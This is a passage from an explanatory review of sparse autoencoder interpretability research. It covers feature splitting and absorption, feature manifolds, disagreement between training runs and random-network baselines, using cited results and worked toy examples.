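Some of the extra features in a larger dictionary represent concepts that a smaller one lacks. Templeton and colleagues found a group of earthquake features in their two larger SAEs with no counterpart in the smallest. Others divide up a concept that the smaller dictionary already had, which is called feature splitting. In an early case from *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), a feature for base64, a way of writing binary data as text, became three in a larger SAE, for letters, digits and encoded ASCII. In Claude 3 Sonnet, one San Francisco feature became two in the middle-sized SAE and eleven in the largest.

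Splitting can remove a concept as well as refine it. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes a punctuation feature that splits into features for commas, full stops and question marks, with none left for punctuation in general. If the network uses the general category, the larger dictionary describes the network less well. A milder version, absorption, leaves the general feature in place but with gaps, as when a feature for numbers stops responding to dates once dates have their own feature. Rare concepts don't seem especially prone to absorption. In tests on the 26 letters of the alphabet, *C²R* (2026), which proposes a training method to reduce both problems, found absorption rates for Q, J and X no higher than those for common letters.

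Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, developed a method to test whether a feature in a larger SAE carries information that a smaller SAE lacks. They compared eight SAEs for one layer of GPT-2 small, with 768 to 98,304 features, and two for Gemma 2 2B. The method, called stitching, adds a feature from the larger SAE to the smaller one. If the reconstruction error falls, the feature's information is new, and if it rises, the smaller SAE already had that information. For example, when the smaller SAE reconstructs the activation (3, 0) exactly, adding a feature that also contributes (3, 0) changes the total to (6, 0) and raises the squared error from 0 to 9.

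Testing every combination would take too much computation, so Leask and colleagues used cosine similarity as a shortcut. In GPT-2, a feature whose closest match in the smaller SAE scored below 0.7 usually lowered the error. By this standard, 657 of the 1,536 features in the second-smallest SAE, or 43 per cent, were new compared with the smallest. One responded to the phrase "make sure", and the smallest SAE's reconstructions were noticeably worse on text that activated this feature.

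The remaining features overlapped with old ones, some with several at once, which splitting doesn't explain. Leask and colleagues illustrate a possible explanation using a network that represents three colours and three shapes. A small SAE can learn six features, one for each colour and shape, and use two of them for a blue square, while a larger one can learn all nine combinations and use only one. Using one feature instead of two lowers the penalty, as in the earlier toy example of harmful content and refusal. Those two merged because they always occurred together, but blue and square can merge even when colour and shape vary independently, as long as the dictionary has room for the combinations.

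To look for such combinations in practice, they trained a second SAE on the feature directions of a GPT-2 SAE with 49,152 features. The second SAE split the feature for Albert Einstein into parts for scientists, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words starting with a capital E. Given only the descriptions of a feature's parts, a language model picked the right feature from five options 73 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent by chance. The parts also resembled the features of a small SAE trained directly on the network. But they accounted for only 55 per cent of the variation in the directions, so the large SAE's features are more than recombinations of a small SAE's features.

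Leask and colleagues conclude that no dictionary size gives a complete list of indivisible features. A small SAE misses some features, and a larger one adds some of these but splits or combines others. Their evidence comes from two fairly small models and from SAEs far smaller than Anthropic's, so the balance between adding new features and splitting or combining others may change at larger sizes. In the Claude results, both new features and splitting still appear at a dictionary size of 34 million.

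They advise trying several sizes and keeping whichever suits the task. That is sensible for building a classifier. But when the task is to find out what a network represents, keeping the size that gives an expected concept a neat feature is hidden supervision.

### Continuous structures

Networks also represent some things as a range of values instead of a single direction. Leask and colleagues cite work in which a group of GPT-2 features reconstructs the days of the week as a cycle. Such a structure is called a feature manifold, and an SAE can keep dividing it into smaller pieces. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) worked out how this could use up a dictionary, leaving fewer features for rare concepts, in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*.

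They treat training as dividing a fixed number of SAE features among the network's features to minimize the average loss. If every network feature is a single direction with the same strength, the best solution assigns one SAE feature to each network feature, from most to least common, until the SAE features run out. Doubling the size of the dictionary then doubles the number of network features it captures.

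In small experiments with 4, 8 and 24 SAE features on a circular structure, however, Michaud and colleagues found that the loss kept falling slightly as the number of features grew, with each feature covering a shorter arc. Suppose such a structure is active on one token in ten, and going from 8 to 24 features lowers the loss by 0.01 each time it is active. The average loss then falls by 0.001, or about 0.00006 for each of the 16 added features. A feature for a separate concept that occurs on one token in 100,000 lowers the average loss by at most 0.00001 if omitting the concept adds 1 to the loss each time it occurs. The SAE would therefore use all 16 features on the circle and none on the rare concept.

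In the general version, the frequency of the ith most common network feature is proportional to i^−(1+α), and the loss on a structure with n SAE features is proportional to n^−β. If β is smaller than α, the number of network features found, D, grows more slowly than the dictionary size, N:

D ∝ N^((1+β)/(1+α))

With α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, the exponent is 0.7, so a dictionary 100 times as large finds only about 25 times as many features. In a simulation where only the most common feature was continuous, an SAE with 100 million features found just 3 million.

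It is unclear whether this happens in real networks. The value of 0.05 comes from SAEs trained on hollow spheres in six to eight dimensions, where every point has the same strength. When Michaud and colleagues let the strength vary, which they consider more realistic, adding features stopped improving the SAEs after about two per dimension. They also looked for tightly packed directions in SAEs trained on Gemma 2 2B and found few. They found more in an image model, but these could have been duplicates.

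*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) distinguishes two ways of dividing up a manifold. In one, the pieces barely overlap; in the other, they overlap so much that no small group of features covers the whole. In both cases, researchers have to use the activations to work out which features belong together. *The Geometric Wall* (2026) reports that the benefit of a larger dictionary differs between layers of the same network. In its experiments on artificial manifolds, the number of dimensions determined how quickly reconstruction improved as the dictionary grew, and curvature determined the error that remained at the largest size tested. A dictionary size that works well at one layer may therefore work poorly at another.

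### What it costs to find rarer concepts

Concepts that appear more often in the chosen text are thus more likely to get a feature, which they need to reach the later stages of labelling and selection. Unexpected concepts can be common. Templeton and colleagues found features for particular positions in a list, whatever the list contained. Lists are common, but few people would have thought to look for "third item". Still, people have had more opportunity to notice and name common patterns than rare ones, so many unexpected concepts may well be too rare to get a feature.

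An SAE's features may still carry some information about concepts below that threshold. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) describes an experiment that withheld pictures of the tench, a freshwater fish, from SAE training. The SAE's features could still pick out tenches, though less accurately. Measuring that accuracy required labels for the tench pictures, and researchers don't have labels for a concept they haven't thought of. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) examined a collection of bird photographs with very few purple underparts. The SAE feature matched to that attribute retrieved four birds without purple underparts.

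Covering rarer concepts with a larger dictionary would take much more compute. Templeton and colleagues estimate that an SAE needs about a billion live features to capture a concept that appears once in a billion tokens. They also expect the amount of training text to grow in proportion to the number of features. Since compute depends on the number of features multiplied by the amount of text, it would grow with the square of the number of features. Going from 12 million live features to a billion would take nearly 7,000 times as much compute, even if every added feature stayed active. In 2024 they thought that finding all the features in Claude 3 Sonnet would take far more compute than was used to train the model. Training methods have since improved, and Korznikov and colleagues report only 0.1 per cent dead features in their trained SAEs, but those for Gemma 2 2B had only about 74,000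 features.

Rare features also take a lot of text to label. Paulo and colleagues gave their explainer 40 activating examples per feature. Collecting that many for a feature active once in a billion tokens would take about 40 billion tokens. Their run of 10 million tokens would contain, on average, less than one example of a concept at the threshold of Anthropic's largest SAE.

Changing the training text can give a rare concept its own feature in a much smaller dictionary. Suppose medical writing makes up 1 per cent of a general collection, and a drug reaction appears once in a billion tokens, always in medical texts. In a purely medical collection, it appears once in 10 million tokens. If the threshold depends on the SAE's training text, the reaction would then have a slightly better than even chance of its own feature with 12 million live features, rather than the billion that general text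 would require. But concepts that never occur in medical texts disappear from the data. Replacing just half of the general collection with medical texts would still halve the frequency of concepts found only in non-medical texts, so some concepts just above the threshold would drop below it.

Adding text about one specific concept, as Anthropic did with biological weapons, is the most efficient way to make that concept more frequent in the training data, but researchers must already be able to describe it well enough to collect or write examples. Researchers who train on medical texts in general could find a drug reaction that none of them had heard of, but they would still have to choose medicine in advance.

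## The same data with another seed, sparsity level or architecture

Even when the network, training text and dictionary size are fixed, SAEs learn different features from one training run to the next. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs on the same activations in the same order and changed only the random seed. On Llama 3 8B, with 131,000 features per SAE, 30 per cent of the features in one SAE had a counterpart in the other. On Pythia 160M, a small open research model, with about 33,000 features per SAE, the share was 42 per cent.

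### Matching features between runs

An SAE's features come in no particular order, so feature 12 in one run may correspond to feature 9,000 in another. The simplest method pairs each feature with the most similar one in the other SAE, but then several features can end up with the same partner. Paulo and Belrose used the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity. Suppose one SAE has the features a₁ and a₂, the other has b₁ and b₂, and their cosine similarities are these:

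| | b₁ | b₂ |
|---|---|---|
| a₁ | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| a₂ | 0.85 | 0.10 |

Both a₁ and a₂ are closest to b₁. Pairing a₁ with b₁ leaves a₂ with b₂, for a total of 1.00. Pairing a₁ with b₂ and a₂ with b₁ gives 1.65, so the algorithm uses the second pairing.

Paulo and Belrose ran the algorithm once on the encoder directions and once on the decoder directions. They counted a feature as shared only if it had the same partner in both runs, with a similarity of at least 0.7 in each. Pairing every feature with its nearest neighbour instead gave almost the same proportion of shared features.

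The overlap fell as the dictionary or the number of active features grew, and rose with longer training. ReLU SAEs trained with a sparsity penalty overlapped more than top-k SAEs, even at the same sparsity level.

The share of features without a counterpart fell slowly as the number of runs grew. With nine seeds, about 35 per cent of an SAE's features still had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Some of these unmatched features are easy to describe. One was active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label had a detection score of 0.865. The feature paired with it in another run had a similarity of only 0.10 and was active on fragments of words. A good label is therefore weak evidence that a feature will recur, and any single run lacks some features that a reader would find clear.

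### Which features recur

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, measured recurrence feature by feature. They trained 96 top-k SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features, and counted how often each feature had a match in the other runs. They called a feature stable if it reappeared in at least 95 per cent of runs and unstable if it reappeared in at most 5 per cent. They also compared several designs:

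| Design | Active features | Explained variance | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with penalty | 62 | 83% | 81% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88% | 62% | 3% |
| Top-k | 32 | 86% | 62% | 5% |
| Top-k | 64 | 89% | 52% | 10% |
| Top-k | 80 | 90% | 50% | 12% |

These shares look better than Paulo and Belrose's, but the networks differ and the matching rule used only decoder directions.

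Unstable features contributed little to the reconstruction. Removing them did far less damage than removing stable ones, even when Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many unstable features to make up for their lower frequency. The labels for unstable features also described shallower patterns. The word "substring" appeared in 39 per cent of them, compared with 11 per cent of the labels for stable features.

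Gerasimov and colleagues found that the unstable features of different runs lie in much the same region of activation space, one with fewer effective dimensions than the stable features occupy. They reproduced the effect with 100 generating features, 80 pointing in unrestricted directions and 20 confined to a single plane. SAEs with different seeds agreed almost perfectly on the 80, but features for the 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time. In this experiment, the seed mainly affected how the SAE divided up the plane. That is reassuring about reconstruction, but less so about labels, because an explainer labels each direction separately. (Gerasimov and colleagues don't claim that this explains every unstable feature in a real network.)

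### More training data

More training reduces the disagreement but does not remove it. In the GPT-2 experiments, the unstable share levelled off at about 8 per cent after 10 billion tokens.

Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared this slow convergence with how quickly an SAE becomes good at reconstruction. They trained four SAE designs on activations from three language models, using 5, 25 or 50 million tokens, and compared each SAE with a reference trained on 500 million. By 25 million tokens, reconstruction was generally very close to the reference. The features were not, as the figures for Gemma 2 2B show:

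| Design | Tokens | Same partner by encoder and decoder | Also at least 0.7 similar on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 5 million | 76% | 28% |
| ReLU | 50 million | 85% | 47% |
| BatchTopK | 5 million | 67% | 2% |
| BatchTopK | 50 million | 83% | 29% |

The looser criterion can pair features with little in common. In one pair, the small-data feature was active on the word "average" and its partner on mathematical formatting. In two of the three pairs that Ghosh and colleagues print, both features have the same index number in their SAEs, which is very unlikely to happen by chance among thousands of features. The runs therefore probably started from the same random weights, and some of the agreement may come from that shared start. If so, runs with different seeds would agree even less.

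Ghosh and colleagues also compared randomly sampled activations with activations chosen to be as different from one another as possible. The random samples gave better reconstruction, but the diverse samples gave higher automated label scores in 79 per cent of comparisons. The best choice of training data would therefore depend on whether a researcher judges SAEs by their labels or by reconstruction.

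### Replacing the encoder

In *Beyond SAEs*, Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026) suspect that the encoder causes part of the inconsistency, because it estimates every feature's value in a single pass. The toy dictionary from the first section, with f₁ = (1, 0), f₂ = (0, 1) and f₃ = (0.6, 0.8), shows how a single pass can go wrong. For the activation (3, 4), an encoder without offsets computes the values 3, 4 and 5. With k = 2, it keeps the two largest values, and the decoder returns 4f₂ + 5f₃ = (3, 8), a squared error of 16. An encoder can learn weights that reduce such errors, but it has to apply the same weights to every activation.

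Sparse coding, an older technique, instead searches for the best values for each activation separately:

minimise ½‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖c‖₁, with no value below zero

With λ = 0.1, the solution for (3, 4) is c = (0, 0, 4.9). The penalty selects the right feature but makes its value slightly too small, so Choi and colleagues refit the selected values without the penalty, which gives 5. Their method, ConSDL, does this for every activation before each update of the dictionary. It also penalises features that are active together and point in nearly the same direction.

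On synthetic data, ConSDL recovered the generating features almost perfectly in all 16 settings, including some where ordinary SAEs did badly. On two vision models and two language models, ConSDL's matched features from different seeds had an average cosine similarity of 0.84. That is 17.6 per cent higher than the average of six SAE designs, but only 1.9 per cent higher than the best of them. The gain over the best competitor was larger, at 13.3 per cent, for how similarly the matched features activated on the same inputs. ConSDL takes more compute to train, and Choi and colleagues tested it only on small models.

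Their experiments also show that a high consistency score can be misleading. On the vision model CLIP, the method scored higher without its penalty on similar features than with it (0.85 against 0.78), but 5,564 of the 12,288 features learned without the penalty were duplicates.

Consistency also doesn't settle how finely to divide a concept, because two methods could each learn the same features every time and still disagree with each other. A ReLU SAE had one feature for beer bottles and related objects, while ConSDL had several, for bottle necks, bubbles and beer in glasses.

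### Words that start with S

The sparsity level also affects what a feature means. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) studied features for the first letter of a word. It used the term absorption for cases where a general feature fails to activate because a more specific one activates instead. This can happen when one concept always comes with another, as the word "short" always comes with an initial S.

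Suppose ordinary words starting with S give the activation (1, 0), and "short" gives (1, 1), because it has its own meaning as well. The readable solution is one feature for the initial S and another for "short", with both active on "short". An SAE can lower the penalty with this pair instead:

| Feature | Encoder | Decoder direction | Value on other S-words | Value on "short" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
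| "Starts with S" | ReLU(x₁ − x₂) | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 |
| "Short" | ReLU(1.41x₂) | (0.71, 0.71) | 0 | 1.41 |

The autoencoder reconstructs both activations exactly, and it now uses only one feature for "short", which lowers the penalty for that word just as merging harm and refusal did. The feature for the initial S no longer activates on "short", even though the word starts with S, and the direction for "short" now includes part of the S direction.

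Chanin and colleagues found the same pattern in a Gemma Scope SAE trained on Gemma 2 2B. Feature 6510 detected words starting with S fairly well but did not activate on "short". Feature 1085, which responds to variants of "short", activated instead. Its direction had a cosine similarity of 0.12 with a probe trained to detect an initial S, about a fifth of feature 6510's similarity. But its activation on "short" was about five times feature 6510's usual activation, so it added about as much of the S direction as feature 6510 usually does.

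To check whether the network used this information, they asked it for the word's first letter while setting individual features to zero. Zeroing feature 1085 had by far the largest effect on the answer. When they removed the S component from the feature's direction and repeated the test, the effect disappeared.

A detection test could easily miss such a gap. The label "words starting with S" would fit the activating examples, and a random sample of other texts might not contain "short". Chanin and colleagues could see the gap because they could check against the spelling of every word.

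They found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, several hundred of them, and concluded that changing the dictionary size or the sparsity level is unlikely to be enough to fix it. Peng and colleagues are more optimistic. In their SAEs, a feature for words starting with "a" got worse as the dictionary grew, then improved at the largest sizes. The dip disappeared when they gave the smaller SAEs as many active features as the largest, so they suspect that having too few active features causes much of the splitting. Their evidence comes from two text-embedding models and doesn't rule out absorption in other networks.

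### The wrong number of active features

*Sparse but Wrong* varies the sparsity level (L0) of SAEs trained on synthetic data in which 11 generating features are active on average. With L0 set to 11, an SAE learned the generating features exactly. At 18, it learned many of them correctly but mixed others together. At 5, the mixing affected every feature. In a simpler example with a true L0 of 2, even a setting of 1.8 caused the SAE to mix correlated features.

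Nobody knows the true L0 (the number of features active on an input) for a real network, or whether a single value would suit every input. In the first-letter tests, SAEs with a low L0 tended to have features that were seldom wrong when active but missed many words, while those with a high L0 missed fewer words but were wrong more often. The best balance was at 25 to 50 active features in the first half of Gemma 2 2B and 50 to 100 in the second half, but the results varied by letter, and Chanin and colleagues warn against treating these figures as an optimum.

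An SAE can become more reproducible and less accurate at the same time, which complicates the use of seed agreement as a measure of quality. A smaller k makes top-k features more stable, but if k is too small, the SAE mixes features that tend to occur together. Those correlations come from the data, so SAEs trained with different seeds could well learn the same mixtures.

### Shapes that an encoder can pick out

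The encoder's formula also limits which sets of activations a single feature can respond to. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur et al., 2025) calls the set of activations on which a feature is active its receptive field. A feature can isolate a concept only if the encoder allows a receptive field whose shape fits that concept, so choosing an encoder means making an assumption about how the network arranges its concepts.

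Suppose a network represents small, medium and large objects as (1, 0), (2, 0) and (3, 0). A ReLU feature is active on one side of a flat boundary, so if it is active for the medium objects, it must also be active for the small or the large ones. No single ReLU feature can be active only for medium objects. JumpReLU has the same limitation, because its learned threshold only moves the boundary.

A top-k encoder without offsets uses the same features for an activation whatever its size, and only their values differ. Tripling the activation, for example, triples every feature's value and leaves their ranking unchanged. A top-k encoder also allows the same number of features for every input, although a concept spread over ten dimensions may need many more than one that lies along a line. BatchTopK relaxes this limit by letting the number vary between inputs in a batch.

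In each of these cases, the information may still be present in the values or in a combination of features. Other methods treat concepts as points instead of directions. As *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* explains, these methods rebuild each activation as a weighted average of landmarks, so "medium" could have its own landmark.

### What data alone can't determine

Machine-learning researchers studied the general problem before SAEs became popular. In *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) examined methods that try to give each factor behind a set of images, such as colour or position, its own number. They proved that independent factors can be completely mixed in infinitely many ways without changing the distribution of the data. For example, if two independent factors follow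 the same bell curve, rotating the axes by 45 degrees mixes them in this way. A method given only the images can't tell the original factors from the mixed ones without further assumptions. Locatello and colleagues then trained more than 12,000 models on seven datasets. Seeds and settings seemed to matter more than the choice of method, and the researchers found no reliable way to identify the good models without labels.

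Squires and Ravikumar (2026), in *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction*, give a small example of the same ambiguity. Two observations, u and v, each occur half the time. One explanation has two equally common concepts, one that always produces u and one that always produces v. In another, one concept is present three-quarters of the time and produces u in two-thirds of those cases and v in the rest. A second concept, present the other quarter of the time, always produces v. Both explanations fit the data perfectly, but an observation of v identifies the concept with certainty only under the first. Under the second, the two concepts are equally likely.

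SAEs rely on the extra assumption of sparsity, which can be enough to determine the dictionary. Peng and colleagues prove that if activations are sums of a few directions, and the combinations are varied enough, no other dictionary of the same size and sparsity describes them exactly. A smaller dictionary would need at least twice as many active features on some inputs. The proof applies to the best possible dictionary, which training may not find. Paulo and Belrose attribute the differences between seeds to the many local optima of the SAE's loss, which are solutions that small changes can't improve.

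### Choosing among runs

Variation due to the seed, encoder or sparsity level is not in itself hidden supervision, because the seed is arbitrary and the other two reflect general assumptions about the form of features.

That changes when a researcher compares runs and keeps the one with the expected feature. Suppose a feature appears in 10 per cent of runs. One run will probably lack it, but the chance that at least one of ten has it is

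1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65

If a feature usually fails to appear and a paper presents only the run where it did, the feature would look like a discovery about the network, and the published SAE would contain no trace of the selection. Choosing L0 by how clean the first-letter features look has a similar effect, because it uses 26 known concepts to set the sparsity level for every other concept. Hindupur and colleagues suggest designing an encoder around what researchers know about how concepts are arranged in a network. This may well produce better features, but the more specific that knowledge is, the closer using it comes to hidden supervision.

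Several groups want researchers to report agreement between runs. In *Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs*, Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) propose a standard score, the average similarity of matched features over pairs of runs. They report 0.80 for top-k SAEs on a language model. Because the score averages similarity, this doesn't mean that 80 per cent of features recur. Ghosh and colleagues recommend explicit checks whenever a claim concerns individual features. Gerasimov and colleagues built a new SAE from the features that recurred most often across runs. After brief further training, it reconstructed activations almost as well as an ordinary SAE.

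Such checks would show whether a result depends on the seed, but they wouldn't detect the effect of a choice that every run shares. If ten SAEs trained on the same chat logs all learn a feature that merges harm with refusal, the logs may be the cause.

Requiring features to recur could also favour common concepts. Gerasimov and colleagues found that stable features were active on 0.44 per cent of tokens on average, compared with 0.18 per cent for unstable ones. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) tested how far frequency explains stability in top-k SAEs for Pythia 70M. They measured how often a predictor ranks a random stable feature above a random unstable one, where guessing would score 0.5. Frequency alone scored 0.61, and six statistics from a single run together scored 0.87. The best single predictor, at 0.82, was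 how close a feature lies to its ten nearest neighbours in the same SAE. Features in crowded regions recurred more often, the opposite of what Lim and colleagues had expected.

Frequency therefore doesn't fully explain stability, at least for features common enough to test. Lim and colleagues left out any feature active fewer than 100 times in 1.31 million tokens, or about once in 13,000. Their SAEs also had only 8,192 features, so they probably had none for most rare concepts. A concept just common enough to get a feature in some runs is likely to fail a strict test of recurrence. Discarding unstable features would remove it, along with clear but unmatched features such as the one for Supreme Court citations. Researchers could keep such features by reporting how often each one recurs.

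## Readable features from random networks and random dictionaries

A feature can recur in every run and have a clear label even if the network didn't learn it. The pattern may already be in the text, in which case an SAE could find it in almost any activations computed from that text. To test this, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, removed the effect of learning by training SAEs on language models with random weights.

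### Random weights in place of trained ones

They compared five versions of each Pythia model from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. The versions differ in their weights and in their embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens before the first layer.

| Version | Weights | Token embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | Trained | Trained |
| Re-randomised, embeddings kept | Random, with the mean and variance of the trained weights | Trained |
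| Re-randomised throughout | Random, with the mean and variance of the trained weights | Random, but fixed for each token |
| Untrained | Pythia's own starting weights | Pythia's own starting values |
| Control | Trained | New noise every time a token occurs |

A model with random embeddings represents the word "hand" with a meaningless vector, but uses the same vector every time. The control uses a different vector each time "hand" appears, so the model's activations have no stable connection to the word.

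Heap and colleagues trained top-k SAEs on 100 million tokens of RedPajama. Each SAE had 64 times as many features as an activation has entries, with 32 active at a time. They sampled 100 features from each SAE and used Llama 3.1 70B to label them and to score the labels, mainly by fuzzing. The score is the probability that Llama ranks a text with the right tokens marked above one with the wrong tokens marked, so guessing gives 0.5.

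For Pythia 6.9B, the results for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control stayed near chance. Detection results were similar. The random versions' reconstruction quality was also closer to the trained model's than to the control's. The pattern held for other dictionary sizes on Pythia 160M, and for SAEs trained on a billion tokens on two of the models. However, only the smallest model had repeated runs with different seeds, so the experiments could have missed a modest difference in the larger ones.

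In the smallest models, the random versions lagged further behind. Dictionary size may be part of the reason. Each SAE has 64 times as many features as the activations have dimensions. That gives 262,144 features for Pythia 6.9B, about five for every token in the vocabulary, and 32,768 for Pythia 70M, fewer than one per token. Heap and colleagues suspect that features in larger SAEs are more specific, which makes them easier to label.

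Some obvious faults also had little effect on the scores. On Pythia 1B, an SAE with only four active features and a dictionary just twice the activation size reconstructed activations much worse than the standard SAE, but its labels scored about as well. Training on only a million tokens did lower the label scores, sharply in the deeper layers.

### Labels that add or lose a concept

Some of the printed features show how a random network can score respectably. The examples below come from Pythia 6.9B, with shortened labels.

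| Network | Layer | Label | What the printed examples contain | Fuzzing score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, embeddings kept | 12 | Body parts, or objects held in the hand | "Hand", mostly in "on the other hand" | 0.92 |
| Random, embeddings kept | 28 | Medical professionals or maternal figures | "Mother", as in Queen Mother and mother sauces | 0.90 |
| Random throughout | 8 | Quantities, measurements or percentages | DRIFT, FIFTY, GIFT, LIFT, NIFTY | 0.77 |
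| Trained | 16 | Numbers used as identifiers | European street addresses | 0.96 |
| Trained | 28 | Short fragments of words | Procter & Gamble, in all five texts | 0.71 |

The feature labelled as body parts responds to the token "hand", even in a phrase that has nothing to do with bodies. The feature labelled as quantities responds to the letters IFT. Both features respond to text that recurs in the corpus, and the explainer produced a concept to fit that text. The scorer, a copy of the same language model, could then use the label to identify enough of the right tokens.

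Labels for the trained network have the opposite fault of leaving out what a feature seems to respond to. A feature that seems to be about Procter & Gamble got a label about word fragments and a lower score than the feature for "hand". Another feature, in layer 20, is labeled "surnames", but its examples mention Lena Dunham, Angelina Jolie and Helena Bonham Carter. It may respond to actresses, or to the names that follow Lena, Angelina and Helena. The label scores 0.90 even though it leaves out both possibilities.

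Across the six printed features from layers 20 to 28, the average score is 0.75 for the trained network and 0.93 for the random network with trained embeddings. Six features are far too few to rank the networks, but the gap is unsurprising if single tokens are easier to describe than what a trained network computes in its later layers.

A good label with a high score is therefore not enough to show that the network learned the concept, since the concept can come from the corpus and the explainer instead. The explainer can apply familiar human categories even to a network that has learned nothing. This isn't hidden supervision in the strict sense, because researchers looking for different concepts, such as French verbs and refusals, could use the same explainer, Llama 3.1 70B.

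### How structure survives random weights

Text is already sparse, in the sense that any one passage contains only a few of all possible words and topics. Suppose a few directions from a large set represent these in the activations. A layer that multiplies each activation by a matrix W gives

Wx = c₁(Wf₁) + c₂(Wf₂) + c₃(Wf₃) + …

The directions change, but the values c and the number of active features stay the same. In the toy dictionary, f₃ = (0.6, 0.8), and the activation (3, 4) is 5f₃. An arbitrary matrix with the rows (1, −2) and (0.5, 1) turns f₃ into (−1, 1.1) and the activation into (−5, 5.5), which is still five times a single direction. An SAE trained on the new activations could learn that direction instead.

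Real networks also contain non-linear steps, so this algebra isn't a full explanation. Heap and colleagues tested the idea by generating activations from 512 features in 256 dimensions, with about five active at once, and passing them through a small random network with a ReLU step. SAEs could still represent the output with few active features. But the network also made pure noise easier to represent sparsely. The outputs for structured data and noise differed much less than the inputs had. A random network may therefore preserve sparse structure, create it, or both. Heap and colleagues don't claim to know which effect matters more in the Pythia results.

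Sparsity alone doesn't make features readable, though. The control used trained weights, but its labels scored near chance because the same word no longer produced similar activations. In random networks with fixed embeddings, it still does. Each transformer layer adds its output to its input, which helps carry a token's identity to later layers even when the layers compute nothing useful.

### Features that respond to many tokens

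The trained and random networks did differ in how many tokens a feature responds to. Heap and colleagues measured this as the entropy of a feature's activity:

H = −Σ pₜ log pₜ

Here pₜ is the share of the feature's total activation across its strongest examples that falls on token t. If all the activation falls on "record", the entropy is 0. If it is spread evenly over four different words, the entropy is log 4, which is 2 when the logarithm has base 2.

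Entropy rose with depth in trained networks, so features in later layers tended to cover a wider range of tokens. It stayed low in the random networks. The six printed features from layers 20 to 28 have an average entropy of 0.53 for the trained Pythia 6.9B and 0.07 for the random version with trained embeddings.

An SAE's average score hides a difference between the random networks and the trained one. Features that responded to many tokens generally had poor labels in the random networks, but in the trained network some had good labels, as we would expect of features for concepts that can be expressed in many ways. Heap and colleagues therefore conclude that aggregate scores are poor evidence of what SAEs find in trained networks, not that SAEs find nothing there.

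Heap and colleagues acknowledge that entropy is a limited measure of abstraction. Features in the noise control had consistently high entropy but no discernible meaning. Low-entropy features can also reflect a learned distinction. If a network has one feature for "lead" the metal and another for "lead" the verb, each responds to a single token and so has zero entropy, even though the network must use the surrounding words to tell the two meanings apart.

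### A trained network with a random dictionary

Korznikov and colleagues, who also ran the synthetic recovery experiment, used a trained network and introduced randomness in the SAE instead. Their main tests used layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, 500 million tokens of web text and SAEs with 73,728 features, of which 160 were active on average. They compared fully trained SAEs with three restricted versions.

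- In a frozen decoder, the feature directions are random and never change, but the encoder learns when to activate each feature.
- In a soft-frozen decoder, the directions can move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. The encoder learns freely here too.
- In a frozen encoder, the directions that determine when a feature is active are random. Training can adjust only the activation thresholds and the decoder.

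The idea for the soft-frozen version came from watching an SAE train. After 5 per cent of training, explained variance had already reached 0.80 (its final value was 0.86), but most decoder directions had barely moved.

To test interpretability, they sampled 200 features per SAE. GPT-4o mini wrote a label for each feature from up to 15 strongly activating texts, then used it to sort 100 new texts, half of which activated the feature. It sorted correctly 90 per cent of the time for a fully trained BatchTopK SAE and 88 per cent for the soft-frozen version. The abstract by Korznikov and colleagues gives 0.87 against 0.90 without naming the baseline, but the 0.87 is most likely also for the soft-frozen decoder. With a frozen encoder, only about 30 per cent of the features scored above 0.7. Readable features from the restricted SAEs included some for sports team names and words expressing kindness.

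They also ran two tests that don't depend on written feature labels. Sparse probing uses labelled examples to select the feature that best separates a concept, such as positive reviews, and measures how well a classifier does with that feature alone. Causal editing swaps feature values between two tokens. Replacing the values for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo" should make the model place Paris in Japan but still answer that people there speak French.

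| BatchTopK version | Explained variance | Probing, one feature | Probing, five features | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

The abstract's other two comparisons use different baselines, and no single baseline matches the trained SAE on everything. The frozen decoder scores 0.69 on probing, against 0.72 for the trained SAE, and the soft-frozen decoder scores 0.73 on causal editing, against 0.72.

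"Match" is also too strong for many of the results. Korznikov and colleagues repeated the tests on another layer of Gemma and on Llama 3 8B, with three seeds for each version. Fully trained SAEs were significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, in 21 of 30 for one-feature probing and in 20 of 30 for causal editing. With only three seeds, a non-significant gap is weak evidence that two methods are equally good. The interpretability test used a single run. The results do show that an SAE can score surprisingly well when a large part of it is fixed at random.

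### How random the baselines are

A label describes when a feature is active, and the encoder determines that. Both versions with a restricted decoder have a fully trained encoder, so their good labels may reflect what the encoder learned about when to activate each feature. The version with a frozen encoder is the fairest random control for labels, and it was the only one that did clearly worse.

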